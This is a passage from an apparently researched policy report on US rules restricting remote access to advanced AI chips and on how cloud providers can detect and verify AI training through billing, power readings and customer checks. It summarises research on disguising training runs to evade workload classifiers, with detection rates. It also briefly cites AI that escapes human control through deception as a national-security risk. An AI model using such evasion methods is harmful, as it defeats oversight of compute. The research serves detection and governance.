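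The Senate text is also narrow in other ways. It covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent raw computing capacity and run their own software. It would not cover a customer that only sends questions to a finished model, so it would not address distillation of the kind the White House alleged against Moonshot. The Commerce Department would also have to determine that use of the chips "has demonstrated a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Examples include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to acquire, that automates cyberattacks, or that escapes human control through deception. On a strict reading, "has demonstrated" would require BIS to have evidence that a use had already proved dangerous, which would be hard to produce for a model that a customer had not yet trained. The authority would expire after ten years.

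The Senate had not passed either version by early December 2026. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, had long been silent on a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. On 3 December he signaled support for including them in the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counts three such bills. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Remote Access Security Act may be one of the other two, in which case it could become law quickly, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years.

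### What the rule of November 2026 requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the remote-access rule without waiting for the new statute. The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations as an end-use control, which means that the need for a license depends on how the product will be used. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will supply a "significant volume" of compute, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. A significant volume is more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule's text calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, in line with an executive order.

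Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by never asking who will use a cluster. But a seller that asks, receives a credible answer and later discovers it was a lie has probably not broken this provision, because the test is what the seller knew at the time of the transaction. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns their customers.

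Indirect supply means supply through an intermediary. If the provider's immediate customer is a Japanese or Singaporean company that passes the compute on to a Chinese one, the license requirement still applies. It applies whether the Chinese company trains a model or runs one it has already trained, since BIS names both as its concern.

The control still applies after delivery. Suppose a data center in Australia buys chips for Australian customers and two years later begins to supply a Beijing company above the threshold. The owner or operator then needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved or changed owners, because the regulations define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in what an item is for. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the current owner took no part in the original sale.

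Building the chips into another product does not avoid the controls either. Under the *de minimis* exception, export law normally exempts a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts. The new section removes that exception when a company knows there is a prohibited use somewhere in the supply chain.

BIS will consider applications case by case. This gives little indication of how many it will approve, but it is a more open standard than the presumption of denial that Chinese-owned companies outside China face when they buy chips. On paper, a Malaysian provider has a better chance of getting a license to rent H200s to a Chinese company than that company's Malaysian subsidiary has of getting one to buy them.

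BIS requires no license for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. These systems use a great many accelerators, and ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on one, is an obvious beneficiary of the exemption. But a cluster that ranks videos can also train a language model, so someone has to know which it is doing. Tan had warned in May that a control based on the content of the work leaves the provider to tell harmless commercial use from a dangerous training run.

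Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so suppliers will probably have to apply before they learn whether BIS will change it in response.

The rule's other main control requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the tenant is. BIS chose these five countries because it sees a high risk of diversion there. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption for American companies covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in the United States, and it requires monthly reports. An Indonesian company repeating Indosat's purchase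 for INF Tech would face both controls, and it would need a license for the racks even if every tenant were Indonesian. Japan and Australia are not on the list, so Datasection's sites in Osaka and Sydney are subject only to the end-use control. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

### The threshold in chips

A supplier can work out how many chips reach the threshold by dividing 12 million by the TPP of each one. For the H100, that gives

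12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96.

The rule applies above 12 million, so it covers 758 or more H100s (758 total 12,000,656). H100s usually come eight to a server, so in practice the rule starts to apply at 95 servers, or 760 chips.

For Blackwell chips the number is less than half that. Each chip in a GB200 rack performs about 2,500 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,500 × 16 = 40,000. A rack holds 72 of them:

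72 × 40,000 = 2,880,000, and 12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 = 4.17.

Four full racks therefore stay below the threshold, and a fifth goes over it.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200, in a 72-chip rack | 40,000 | 301 (a fifth rack) |

Indosat paid about $100 million for its 32 racks, so five would cost about $16 million, a small order for this industry. The whole Jakarta cluster has a TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold, and Datasection's 5,000 B200s in Osaka total 180 million, or 15 times the threshold. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders would have let a single recipient import each year. However, that allowance covered chips for all kinds of customers, while section 744.24 counts only compute for companies from D:5 countries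 and Macau.

Because BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, it will take fewer chips to reach it with each new generation. Reaching it took 758 of the chips Nvidia announced in 2022 and takes about 300 of those it was selling three years later. Unless BIS raises the threshold, the rule will gradually cover smaller and more ordinary rentals.

TPP is also a rate, so it does not reflect how long a rental lasts. A tenant with 700 H100s for three years gets 2,100 chip-years of computing and stays below the threshold, while a tenant with 1,000 H100s for a month gets about 83 and exceeds it. BIS describes the threshold as a "volume" of compute, but measuring volume would require counting hours as well as chips.

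### A control on chips, still

The rule doesn't declare that renting out a chip is an export. A provider needs a license to move chips into a data center that will serve the tenant, or to use chips already there for that purpose, but not for the rental contract itself. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position considerably but doesn't, on its face, entirely overturn it. The same Beijing company could rent Huawei accelerators in Malaysia without coming under section 744.24, provided nothing else brought the chips under US jurisdiction, because the arrangement would involve no American item.

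BIS (2026) described the aim as aligning protections on remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments. The approach has a practical advantage because BIS can control the Nvidia chips, spare parts and next-generation products that a Malaysian company needs, even though American jurisdiction over the company's services is weak. In harder cases, the approach also has consequences that a direct control on the service would not have.

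BIS says that its end-use control covers data centers "wherever located", but a sale within the United States is still not an export. ByteDance's reported rental of H100s from Oracle in the United States therefore apparently still wouldn't need a license under section 744.24. BIS can act against particular uses, such as help with a weapons program, but Tan describes its domestic tools as limited.

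Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones. Tan thinks they have probably preferred other countries so far because Washington can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. Some members of Congress want to deal with American clouds separately. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would allow providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would go much further, because both versions define remote access by the user's location relative to the chip, so chips in Virginia would count.

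A Chinese customer that rents 700 H100s from a provider with no other Chinese tenants is below the threshold, and its provider needs no license under section 744.24. The provider can't stay below the threshold by spreading a larger rental over several of its own buildings, because the rule adds up "linked" data centers, which are sites on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. The rule is less clear when two unrelated Chinese customers rent 400 H100s each in the same building. Wiley writes of compute for "an entity", Morrison Foerster writes of compute for "companies", and BIS uses both the singular and the plural. Neither customer reaches the threshold if the count is per customer, but the provider needs a license for both if it is per data center.

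The rule also has no evident way to add up what one customer rents from unrelated providers. No single provider would know the total, and section 744.24 applies only to what happens at a data center or a linked group of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and the aggregation method, and that operators with several sites consider keeping compute for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

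Resellers are an easier case, at least in law. Contracting through a Tokyo intermediary would not protect Datasection under the new rule, because the company would still be providing compute indirectly to Tencent, the reported user. Its chief executive's refusal to confirm or deny the customer's name would not protect it either, given how broadly the regulations define knowledge. The rule is harder to apply when the provider really doesn't know who the users are. A reseller may divide a cluster among dozens of customers and change them every month, and the server maker that shipped the cluster a year earlier could not have known who they would be. The duty then falls on whoever later changes the use, which may be the party that BIS can reach least easily.

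For chips exported before 19 November 2026, the rule's effect depends on whether the data center already had large Chinese customers on that date. If it had none and takes one on afterwards, the change of use triggers the license requirement, as described above. If it was already serving them, the chips' use has not changed, and the 90-day provision applies. BIS warns that suppliers who continue without a license will face future export restrictions, which would block their next order of chips. An operator with no plans to buy more American hardware would have less to fear, although BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to it.

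### The argument over authority

Nobody seriously doubts that BIS can restrict exports of a new chip based on what the buyer will do with it. It had end-use controls on supercomputers and weapons programs long before this rule, and the new section works the same way. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar treated the rule as simply closing a loophole.

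BIS's legal case is weaker for chips that left the United States years ago. It depends on treating a new tenant as a new end use, and therefore as a transfer. That fits the wording of the regulations, which have long defined a transfer to include a change of use. But for 17 years BIS had also said that the regulations didn't cover supplying computing capacity. A provider could argue that it has always used its chips to sell compute, and that a new customer doesn't change that use. BIS could reply that its end-use rules have often depended on who benefits from an activity. I think BIS has the stronger argument when a provider turns over a cluster to one Chinese developer. Its argument is weaker for a general cloud where a Chinese company is one of thousands of customers, though such a customer would also be less likely to reach the threshold.

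The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act would insert "provision of remote access to", or similar words, into the Export Control Reform Act dozens of times. A provider could cite this as a sign that Congress knows BIS lacks power over remote access, since the insertions would seem unnecessary if the statute already covered it. This would be fairly weak evidence, because courts are wary of interpreting an old statute in light of a bill that Congress has not passed. The bill's supporters may also want to reach data centers inside the United States, which the existing statute clearly doesn't do. A provider would find it hard to test the question in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's actions under it from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of government agencies.

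Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that companies from D:5 countries or Macau could access remotely. Providers and lawyers had treated such deals, including INF Tech's in Jakarta, as lawful. The firm advises data-center operators and cloud providers to consider their risk of enforcement.

The older law left some room for doubt. Under the May 2026 guidance, the headquarters requirement applies to chips "for" Chinese companies. A regulator could argue that 32 racks bought because one Shanghai start-up had signed a lease were "for" that start-up, whoever held title to them. That argument is much harder to make about a provider that bought its chips first and found Chinese tenants later, and the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 also weigh against it. If BIS thought that deployments like the one in Jakarta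 already needed a license, it had plenty of opportunities to say so, including in May 2026, when it issued guidance on this requirement and told bona fide operators that they could continue.

BIS's announcement of the rule credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The authorship probably has little effect on the rule's validity, because the Commerce Department formally issued it. It may matter more in practice, because BIS will have to decide what counts as a linked data center, a recommender system or an acceptable Chinese tenant under provisions that, by its own account, it did not write.

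## What a cloud provider can see of its customers' work

To comply with the remote-access rule, a provider has to add up the compute it supplies to Chinese companies. To use the exemption for recommender systems, it also has to know what kind of model a cluster is training. Billing records already show that a customer uses many chips, and the provider can often infer from routine measurements whether those chips are training a model or running a finished one. But to find out which model the customer is training, on what data and for what purpose, the provider normally has to inspect the customer's code, data or weights, or ask the customer.

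### What the bill and the order establish

Providers charge by the chip and the hour, so they know how many chips each customer has, of what type and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, explain how to turn these records into an estimate of the compute available to a customer:

compute budget = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use.

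Datasection can estimate from its own contract, without measuring anything, how much compute a tenant could use on its 5,000 B200s in Osaka. Each chip has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, so at 40 percent of that peak, a three-year lease comes to about 4.3 × 10^26 operations. That is enough for about four training runs of 10^26 operations, but the tenant could use the same compute for hundreds of small experiments or a public chatbot. Heim and colleagues consider records of what a customer has rented very hard or impossible for the customer to falsify, because the provider assigns the machines. Names, billing addresses and network addresses are much easier to fake.

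The provider can also infer something about the type of work from the order. Training depends on fast links far more than inference does, so a customer that wants thousands of accelerators on one fast network probably intends to train a large model. This evidence has become weaker because operators now also run single large models across dozens of linked chips.

To be more certain about what a customer is doing, a provider has to take measurements while the work is running. Between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small. The providers said they often already collected data on how hard the chips were working and how much the servers communicated, mainly to optimize their services. The form of rental determines which of these measurements a provider can get.

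| Form | How many chips | Whether the work is training | Which model, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased space (colocation) | The host can estimate this from the power the customer draws | Possibly from fast power readings; internal traffic stays on the customer's equipment | Requires the customer's code, data or weights, which the host does not hold |
| Bare servers | Exact, from billing | From power, duration and traffic on the provider's network; readings from inside the chips are hard to get | Requires code, data or weights on machines the customer administers |
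| Managed cloud | Exact, from billing | From power, traffic, chip readings and the software that schedules jobs | The provider's systems hold the code and data, but contracts and often encryption keep its staff out |
| Cluster built for one tenant | Exact, before construction | Often likely from the network layout and length of lease; afterwards it depends on who administers the machines | Depends on who administers the machines |
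| Access to a finished model | The operator assigns its own chips and counts requests | The operator carries out any fine-tuning itself | The operator handles the inputs, outputs and fine-tuning data, but can't see what the customer does with the outputs |

A host can estimate fairly well how many chips a customer is running from the power they draw. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, for example, a steady 13 megawatts, excluding cooling, corresponds to about 10,000 chips. The duration of heavy use also helps distinguish training from serving a chatbot, because a training run keeps a whole cluster busy day and night for weeks, whereas demand for a chatbot usually rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

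Internet traffic is a less reliable guide. Customers send and receive little during a training run, but they have to bring in the data beforehand and usually move the weights out afterwards. In the Malaysian case, 80 terabytes of training data arrived in suitcases, so a provider monitoring only internet traffic would have missed it.

### Why training leaves a pattern

Each training step runs the model (the forward pass), calculates how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and updates the weights. The chips in a large run have to exchange results at every step, so thousands of them alternate between computing and waiting in unison, about once a second, and the cluster's power draw rises and falls with them.

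Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, modeled this rhythm with parameters from published measurements. In their model, the chips compute for 55 to 80 percent of each step, and power falls by around 30 percent while they exchange results. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, they found that the rhythm changed the power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. The pattern is therefore much stronger in large training runs, which are the ones a regulator would most want to find.

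A single chip shows other signs of training. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so for the same amount of text, training uses roughly three times the energy of running the model. The chip's current also drops briefly during the weight update, because memory speed limits this step and leaves the arithmetic units with less to do.

Running a trained model involves only forward passes. Requests arrive at different times and vary in length, and the serving software regroups them at every step, so the power draw fluctuates irregularly.

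Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model's attempts at a task are inference and only the weight updates look like ordinary training. When attempts are long, generating them can occupy most of the chips most of the time. Developers often run attempts and updates on separate groups of chips that need not be synchronized. A provider might then see a large group that appears to be serving a busy chatbot and a smaller one that trains at irregular intervals.

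Traffic in and out of the data center would still be one clue to whether a customer is running a chatbot or doing reinforcement learning. A chatbot exchanges text with users outside the data center, while most of the text from reinforcement learning stays inside. But testing a finished model, or using it to write training data for another, would look much like reinforcement learning.

### Experiments on recognizing training

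Early research relied on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, published in 2022, which contains readings from more than 3,000 accelerator workloads. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) reached 95 percent accuracy on AI workloads with ten model designs. They warn against expecting the same result in a commercial cloud, because the researchers had run most of the workloads themselves, with standardized software on few types of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for a provider that has to report customers to a regulator.

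By 2026, researchers were getting better results on harder tests. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings contain none of the customer's code or data, and collecting them once a second does not slow the work. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200, and split the recordings into 30-second windows. They then used a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time on runs that were not used to build it.

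It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work. A provider that checked 1,000 ordinary jobs would have to investigate about 30 false alarms. This is manageable for clusters above the BIS threshold, since a provider has few customers who rent them and can question each one.

These readings pass through software on the rented machine, so a customer who controls that software could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by measuring the current from outside, with a probe around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the most recognizable part of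 training.

The evidence that training can be detected from a whole building's power draw comes only from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar to track the rhythm of training in the power readings as it speeds up and slows down. With five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The method needs at least two readings a second, and detection fell to 33 percent with one. One large run accounted for 90 percent of the AI load in the simulation, so detection would be harder in a building with many tenants of similar size. Other work with a regular cycle, including some kinds of inference, can also trigger a detection.

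All three groups tested attempts to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. The improved classifier caught every disguise it had been given examples of. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader knew the classifier's inner workings and used a disguise that was new to the classifier. But it still detected at least 99.6 percent of runs spread over several chips.

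Gargiulo and Kulp detected at least 99 percent of training under three of their four disguises. Under the fourth, they detected 48 to 88 percent at first, and at least 98 percent after adding a rule aimed at the weight update. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. In the simulated building, the best disguise hid 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of observation still exposed 87 percent of the runs. When Kimpson and colleagues tried the effective disguises on a small real model, the model needed roughly two to four times as much compute to learn equally well. That increase would noticeably raise the bill for a developer renting scarce chips at $3 an hour.

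An observer can also detect training without knowing what it looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of an H200 while it did permitted work, then flagged any departure from that recording. The data covered 23.4 hours, including idle time and training. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods with training, disguised or not. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, it depends on an honest first recording. If that recording already contained some training, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault.

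Power readings are much worse at establishing how much calculation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a customer could fit under a given total of energy:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the energy of the declared work + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation.

A provider's billing records cap the total computation a customer could have done, but a power meter adds little if the provider wants to know how a dishonest customer divided that total between declared and hidden work. The energy per operation varies with the size of the numbers, the data and the chip's voltage, and the customer controls most of this. On A100s, the upper limit on hidden work was 116 percent of what the machine could have done in the same period using the declared number format. The limit can exceed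 100 percent because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41 percent. With much more information about the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 percent.

The 2026 experiments used at most eight chips at once, and none of the training described was reinforcement learning. Because of the small scale, the results probably understate how well a provider could recognize large conventional training runs, since synchronization across chips strengthens the pattern. The lack of reinforcement learning matters more, because frontier developers now use a lot of it and there is no comparable measurement of how well a provider could recognize it.

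### The case for providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use cloud providers to help oversee AI, much as they use banks to help oversee money transfers. Frontier development needs so much hardware that most developers rent it, and only a limited number of companies can supply it. A regulator can therefore work with those companies instead of looking for every developer. The providers already hold much of the relevant information and can act on a single customer, whereas a chip ban affects a whole country.

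"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes four roles for cloud providers. They would secure models and data against theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify what customers say about their work, and restrict customers who break the rules. In practice, a provider would first list the clusters it sells that could train a frontier model. It would confirm the identity of anyone who wanted one and ask what the cluster was for. Automated classification would then check the answer, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases. Most customers would never be scrutinized because they rent too little.

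The paper's main example of governments starting to use providers this way was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The argument has therefore lost one of its legal bases, although the 2026 experiments have strengthened its technical side.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the argument to inference. Laws that single out powerful models mostly do so by training compute, but developers increasingly improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The same providers supply compute for both training and inference. But training customers are few and commit to long leases, whereas inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many generated automatically by software. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy. Ansari reviewed 20 methods of oversight and found that the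 basic technology for 15 was already in commercial use, but that none was adequate if a capable state was itself running the model.

### What limits the view

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a chip usually has to decrypt the data to calculate with it. Confidential computing protects data during the calculation too, using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that hides code and data even from whoever operates the machine. Nvidia's H100 and the main data-center processors from AMD and Intel support it. A provider that rents out machines in this mode could lose any practical way to inspect a customer's model. It would still know how many chips the customer had, how long they ran, how much power they drew and how much data passed between servers.

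The same technology could also give a provider more information. A protected processor can produce a signed statement about the software it is running, so a customer could prove, for example, that it had not used a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues hoped regulators could eventually rely on such proofs, but noted that nobody had fully validated them in commercial conditions. The provider would have to require them in the lease, since a customer with something to hide would have no reason to volunteer them.

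Even where encryption doesn't stop them, cloud companies generally promise in their contracts not to open customers' data without permission, except to keep the system working or comply with the law. A provider can keep this promise and still recognize AI training from power and network traffic readings, which contain no customer content. It would need to state in its terms that it collects the readings for this purpose. European data-protection law mainly protects individuals, and these customers are large companies, so it restricts such monitoring less than it may seem to.

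Bare servers are a more serious technical limit. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its programs and not the operating system, but on a bare server the tenant controls both. The provider would have to rely on what it can measure from outside, such as power use and the traffic through its switches. Probes like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used would help, but someone would have to install and guard them, and their experiment covered one chip rather than thousands.

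According to Tan, providers generally say that they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly for privacy, although they have the technical ability to do so. Providers also used to have legal reasons to avoid learning about their customers. In 2023, CSET pointed out that US providers had no duty to record where their customers were or which chips they used. If BIS had restricted cloud services at that time, a provider would have been liable only if BIS later discovered that it had known about a prohibited service. The remote-access rule makes deliberate ignorance riskier only for facts that determine whether a license is required, chiefly the location of the customer's headquarters and the amount of compute. It gives a provider little reason to find out whether a licensed tenant is training a dangerous model.

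The recommender exemption does give a provider a reason to look at what its customers run, but relying on it requires a finer distinction than most of the experiments tested. They separated training from inference, whereas the provider must separate recommender systems from other models. Recommender systems use memory and networks differently from language models, so a classifier could probably learn to tell typical examples apart, though it would be less reliable if the customer wanted to mislead it. Many providers will probably rely on the customer's word.

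### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2025 Microsoft investigated a customer's undisclosed use of its services without opening the customer's data. The case involved storage and AI services rather than a training cluster, but few cloud companies have described such an investigation so openly.

Microsoft supplied software, cloud services and AI services, including translation, to Israel's Ministry of Defense. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, it said an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

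On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had cut off some of the unit's services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025).

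Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees how the company had reached that decision in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the reviewers had never opened the ministry's content and had used Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. These records supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments."

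Microsoft most likely had some of those records during its first review. The storage bills did not show that the files were phone calls, and Microsoft could make sense of them only when outsiders gave it a specific allegation to check. It then took seven weeks to act. A large training run would be easier to notice than stored files because its scale and rhythm are unusual. But if the objection is to the model's purpose, a provider is in much the same position as Microsoft was, and may need a tip from someone who knows that purpose.

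### Hosts, utilities, lenders and chip makers

A host that leases space to a cloud provider could also notice a large cluster. It knows how much power and cooling each tenant uses, and its staff can see the machines. The host may know nothing about the provider's customers, but it is well placed to install a meter that neither the provider nor its customers control, the arrangement Kimpson and colleagues had in mind.

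An electricity utility knows about a large site long before it opens, because the owner has to request a connection. Once the site is running, the utility sees the combined load of all the tenants. Training can make that load swing enough for grid operators to treat it as an engineering problem. But billing meters normally record totals over many minutes, which is far too slow to show swings that repeat every second. A utility could tell that a site was large and busy, but it would need faster equipment to recognize training.

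Lenders see more of a neocloud's contracts than of its machines. A bank that finances the chips will usually want to know who will pay the rent, for how long and at what price, because the rent repays the loan. The documents Bloomberg found about 32 servers in Qingyang included such details and named Moonshot as the tenant, although Moonshot disputed them. Loan papers can connect a customer to a cluster even when an intermediary signs the lease. They are much less likely to describe the customer's work, and a customer or provider that pays in cash leaves no such papers.

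Chip makers and server makers know the size of an order, its first destination and the networking equipment that goes with it. They can also check further down the supply chain, as Nvidia and its vendors did when they audited end users in Southeast Asia. They may learn more after a sale from requests for repairs and technical support. They do not normally see which jobs run on the chips, and they may never learn that a provider has changed tenants.

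The chips' own readings could be made more trustworthy, which Rahman and Tajdari consider essential when the hardware's operator is the one with something to hide. The chip would have to protect its readings from tampering and sign them, so that nobody could substitute a recording of innocent work. The monitoring software would need similar protection. Kimpson and colleagues note that such protected readings do not yet exist.

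## What providers must find out about who their customers are

A provider can tell from measurements that a cluster is training a model, but rarely which model or whose it is. To learn that, the provider has to question its customer and check the answers. An identity check can cover who signs the contract, who owns the signing company, who will use the chips and what they will use them for. In Datasection's reported deal in Osaka, the Tokyo company NowNaw signed the contract and Tencent was the user, so a provider that checked only the signature would have recorded a Japanese customer.

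A law can require a provider to check a customer, report them to a government or refuse them service, and it can impose any of these duties without the others. People often use "know your customer" for all three, which makes some rules sound stricter than they are.

### How banks do it

Most plans for how cloud providers should identify customers borrow from banking. In the United States, a bank that opens an account for a company first collects its name, address and registration number and checks them against official documents. It then asks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, even through other companies. The bank generally has to identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent, plus one person who runs the business. If a Delaware company is wholly owned by a Cypriot company, and one woman owns half of the Cypriot company, the bank should have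 her name on file.

The bank also compares these names with sanctions lists. Once the account is open, the bank watches for warning signs, such as payments much larger than the customer's business would explain. It keeps the identity records for five years after the account closes.

Banking law separates the three duties. A bank that suspects a crime must file a report with the Treasury, normally within 30 days, and may not tell the customer. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report. After filing, the bank may keep the account open, and many banks do, but it must block the customer's money or turn the customer away if the customer's name is on a sanctions list.

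In 2021, the Commerce Department asked cloud companies what information they collected before opening an account. The answers varied, but the usual minimum was an email address and a means of payment.

### The American proposal of January 2024

The United States came closest to a general duty to identify customers with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which proposed that American companies renting out computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers. National Law Review compared the required program to the customer information that banks keep, and Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* described it as regulation more commonly associated with finance.

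Two presidential orders led to the proposal. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered rules on customer identification because foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and quickly moving to new ones. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a concern about foreigners training large models that could help with such attacks. Export controls on chips were not the reason for either part of the proposal.

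Under the proposal, a provider would verify the foreign company that opened the account and identify its beneficial owners. To identify the actual users, the provider would have to make its foreign resellers run similar checks. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* lists this duty among the main requirements. Purpose would matter only if a foreign customer was training a large model that could be useful in cyberattacks.

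It also contained all three duties. Providers would verify customers and report such training runs to the department, giving at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. A foreign reseller that did not supply the same information could no longer resell the service. After an investigation, the department could order providers to close or restrict the accounts of a particular foreigner or of customers from a country where abuse was common.

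The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and the proposal apparently never became a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order but, according to a White House notice, continued the national emergency on which the 2021 order rests. The department can therefore still require identity checks, but the order that called for the reports on AI training and much of the reseller scheme is no longer in force.

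Even if finalized, the rules would have missed most of the publicly known rentals because they would have applied only to American providers. Oracle would have had to verify ByteDance, which it already knew well, but Indosat, Datasection and the Malaysian data centers are foreign companies and would not have been covered. Commenters argued that the rules should also exempt the foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

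### Checks in exchange for chips

BIS has had more success making checks a condition of getting hardware. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says the government expects data centers to do risk-based due diligence in exchange for access to controlled items. This approach also reaches foreign companies, because they need the chips.

In October 2024 BIS opened an early, voluntary program that let data centers get approval in advance and then receive chips with less delay. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), applicants might have to provide detailed information about their customers, and the host country's government would have to assure the U.S. government that the technology would be safe.

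The January 2026 rule on sales of H200-class chips to China has the most specific customer checks so far. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to submit a description of the buyer's screening procedures with the license application. The exporter must also list intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. Military users, companies on the Entity List and weapons programs may not have remote access.

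The rule also bars a buyer that rents out the chips from passing on the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. This makes it harder for an acceptable company to train a model for an unacceptable one. Read literally, the rule would also require BIS's permission before a customer published its weights for anyone to download, as Chinese developers often do.

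A list of users works for a buyer with a few large tenants but much less well for a Chinese cloud company, since nearly all its customers would belong on the list and many would arrive after the license was granted. The exporter is also certifying facts about the cloud company's customers, whom it never meets. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it is difficult for officials in Washington to check who logs in to a server in Shanghai.

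For data centers outside China, the remote-access rule is now the main source of duties. It requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This goes further than the headquarters test that decides whether a license is needed. For example, a provider should find out if a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a Malaysian customer. That stake alone does not mean a license is required, but it is a reason to ask who will actually use the chips.

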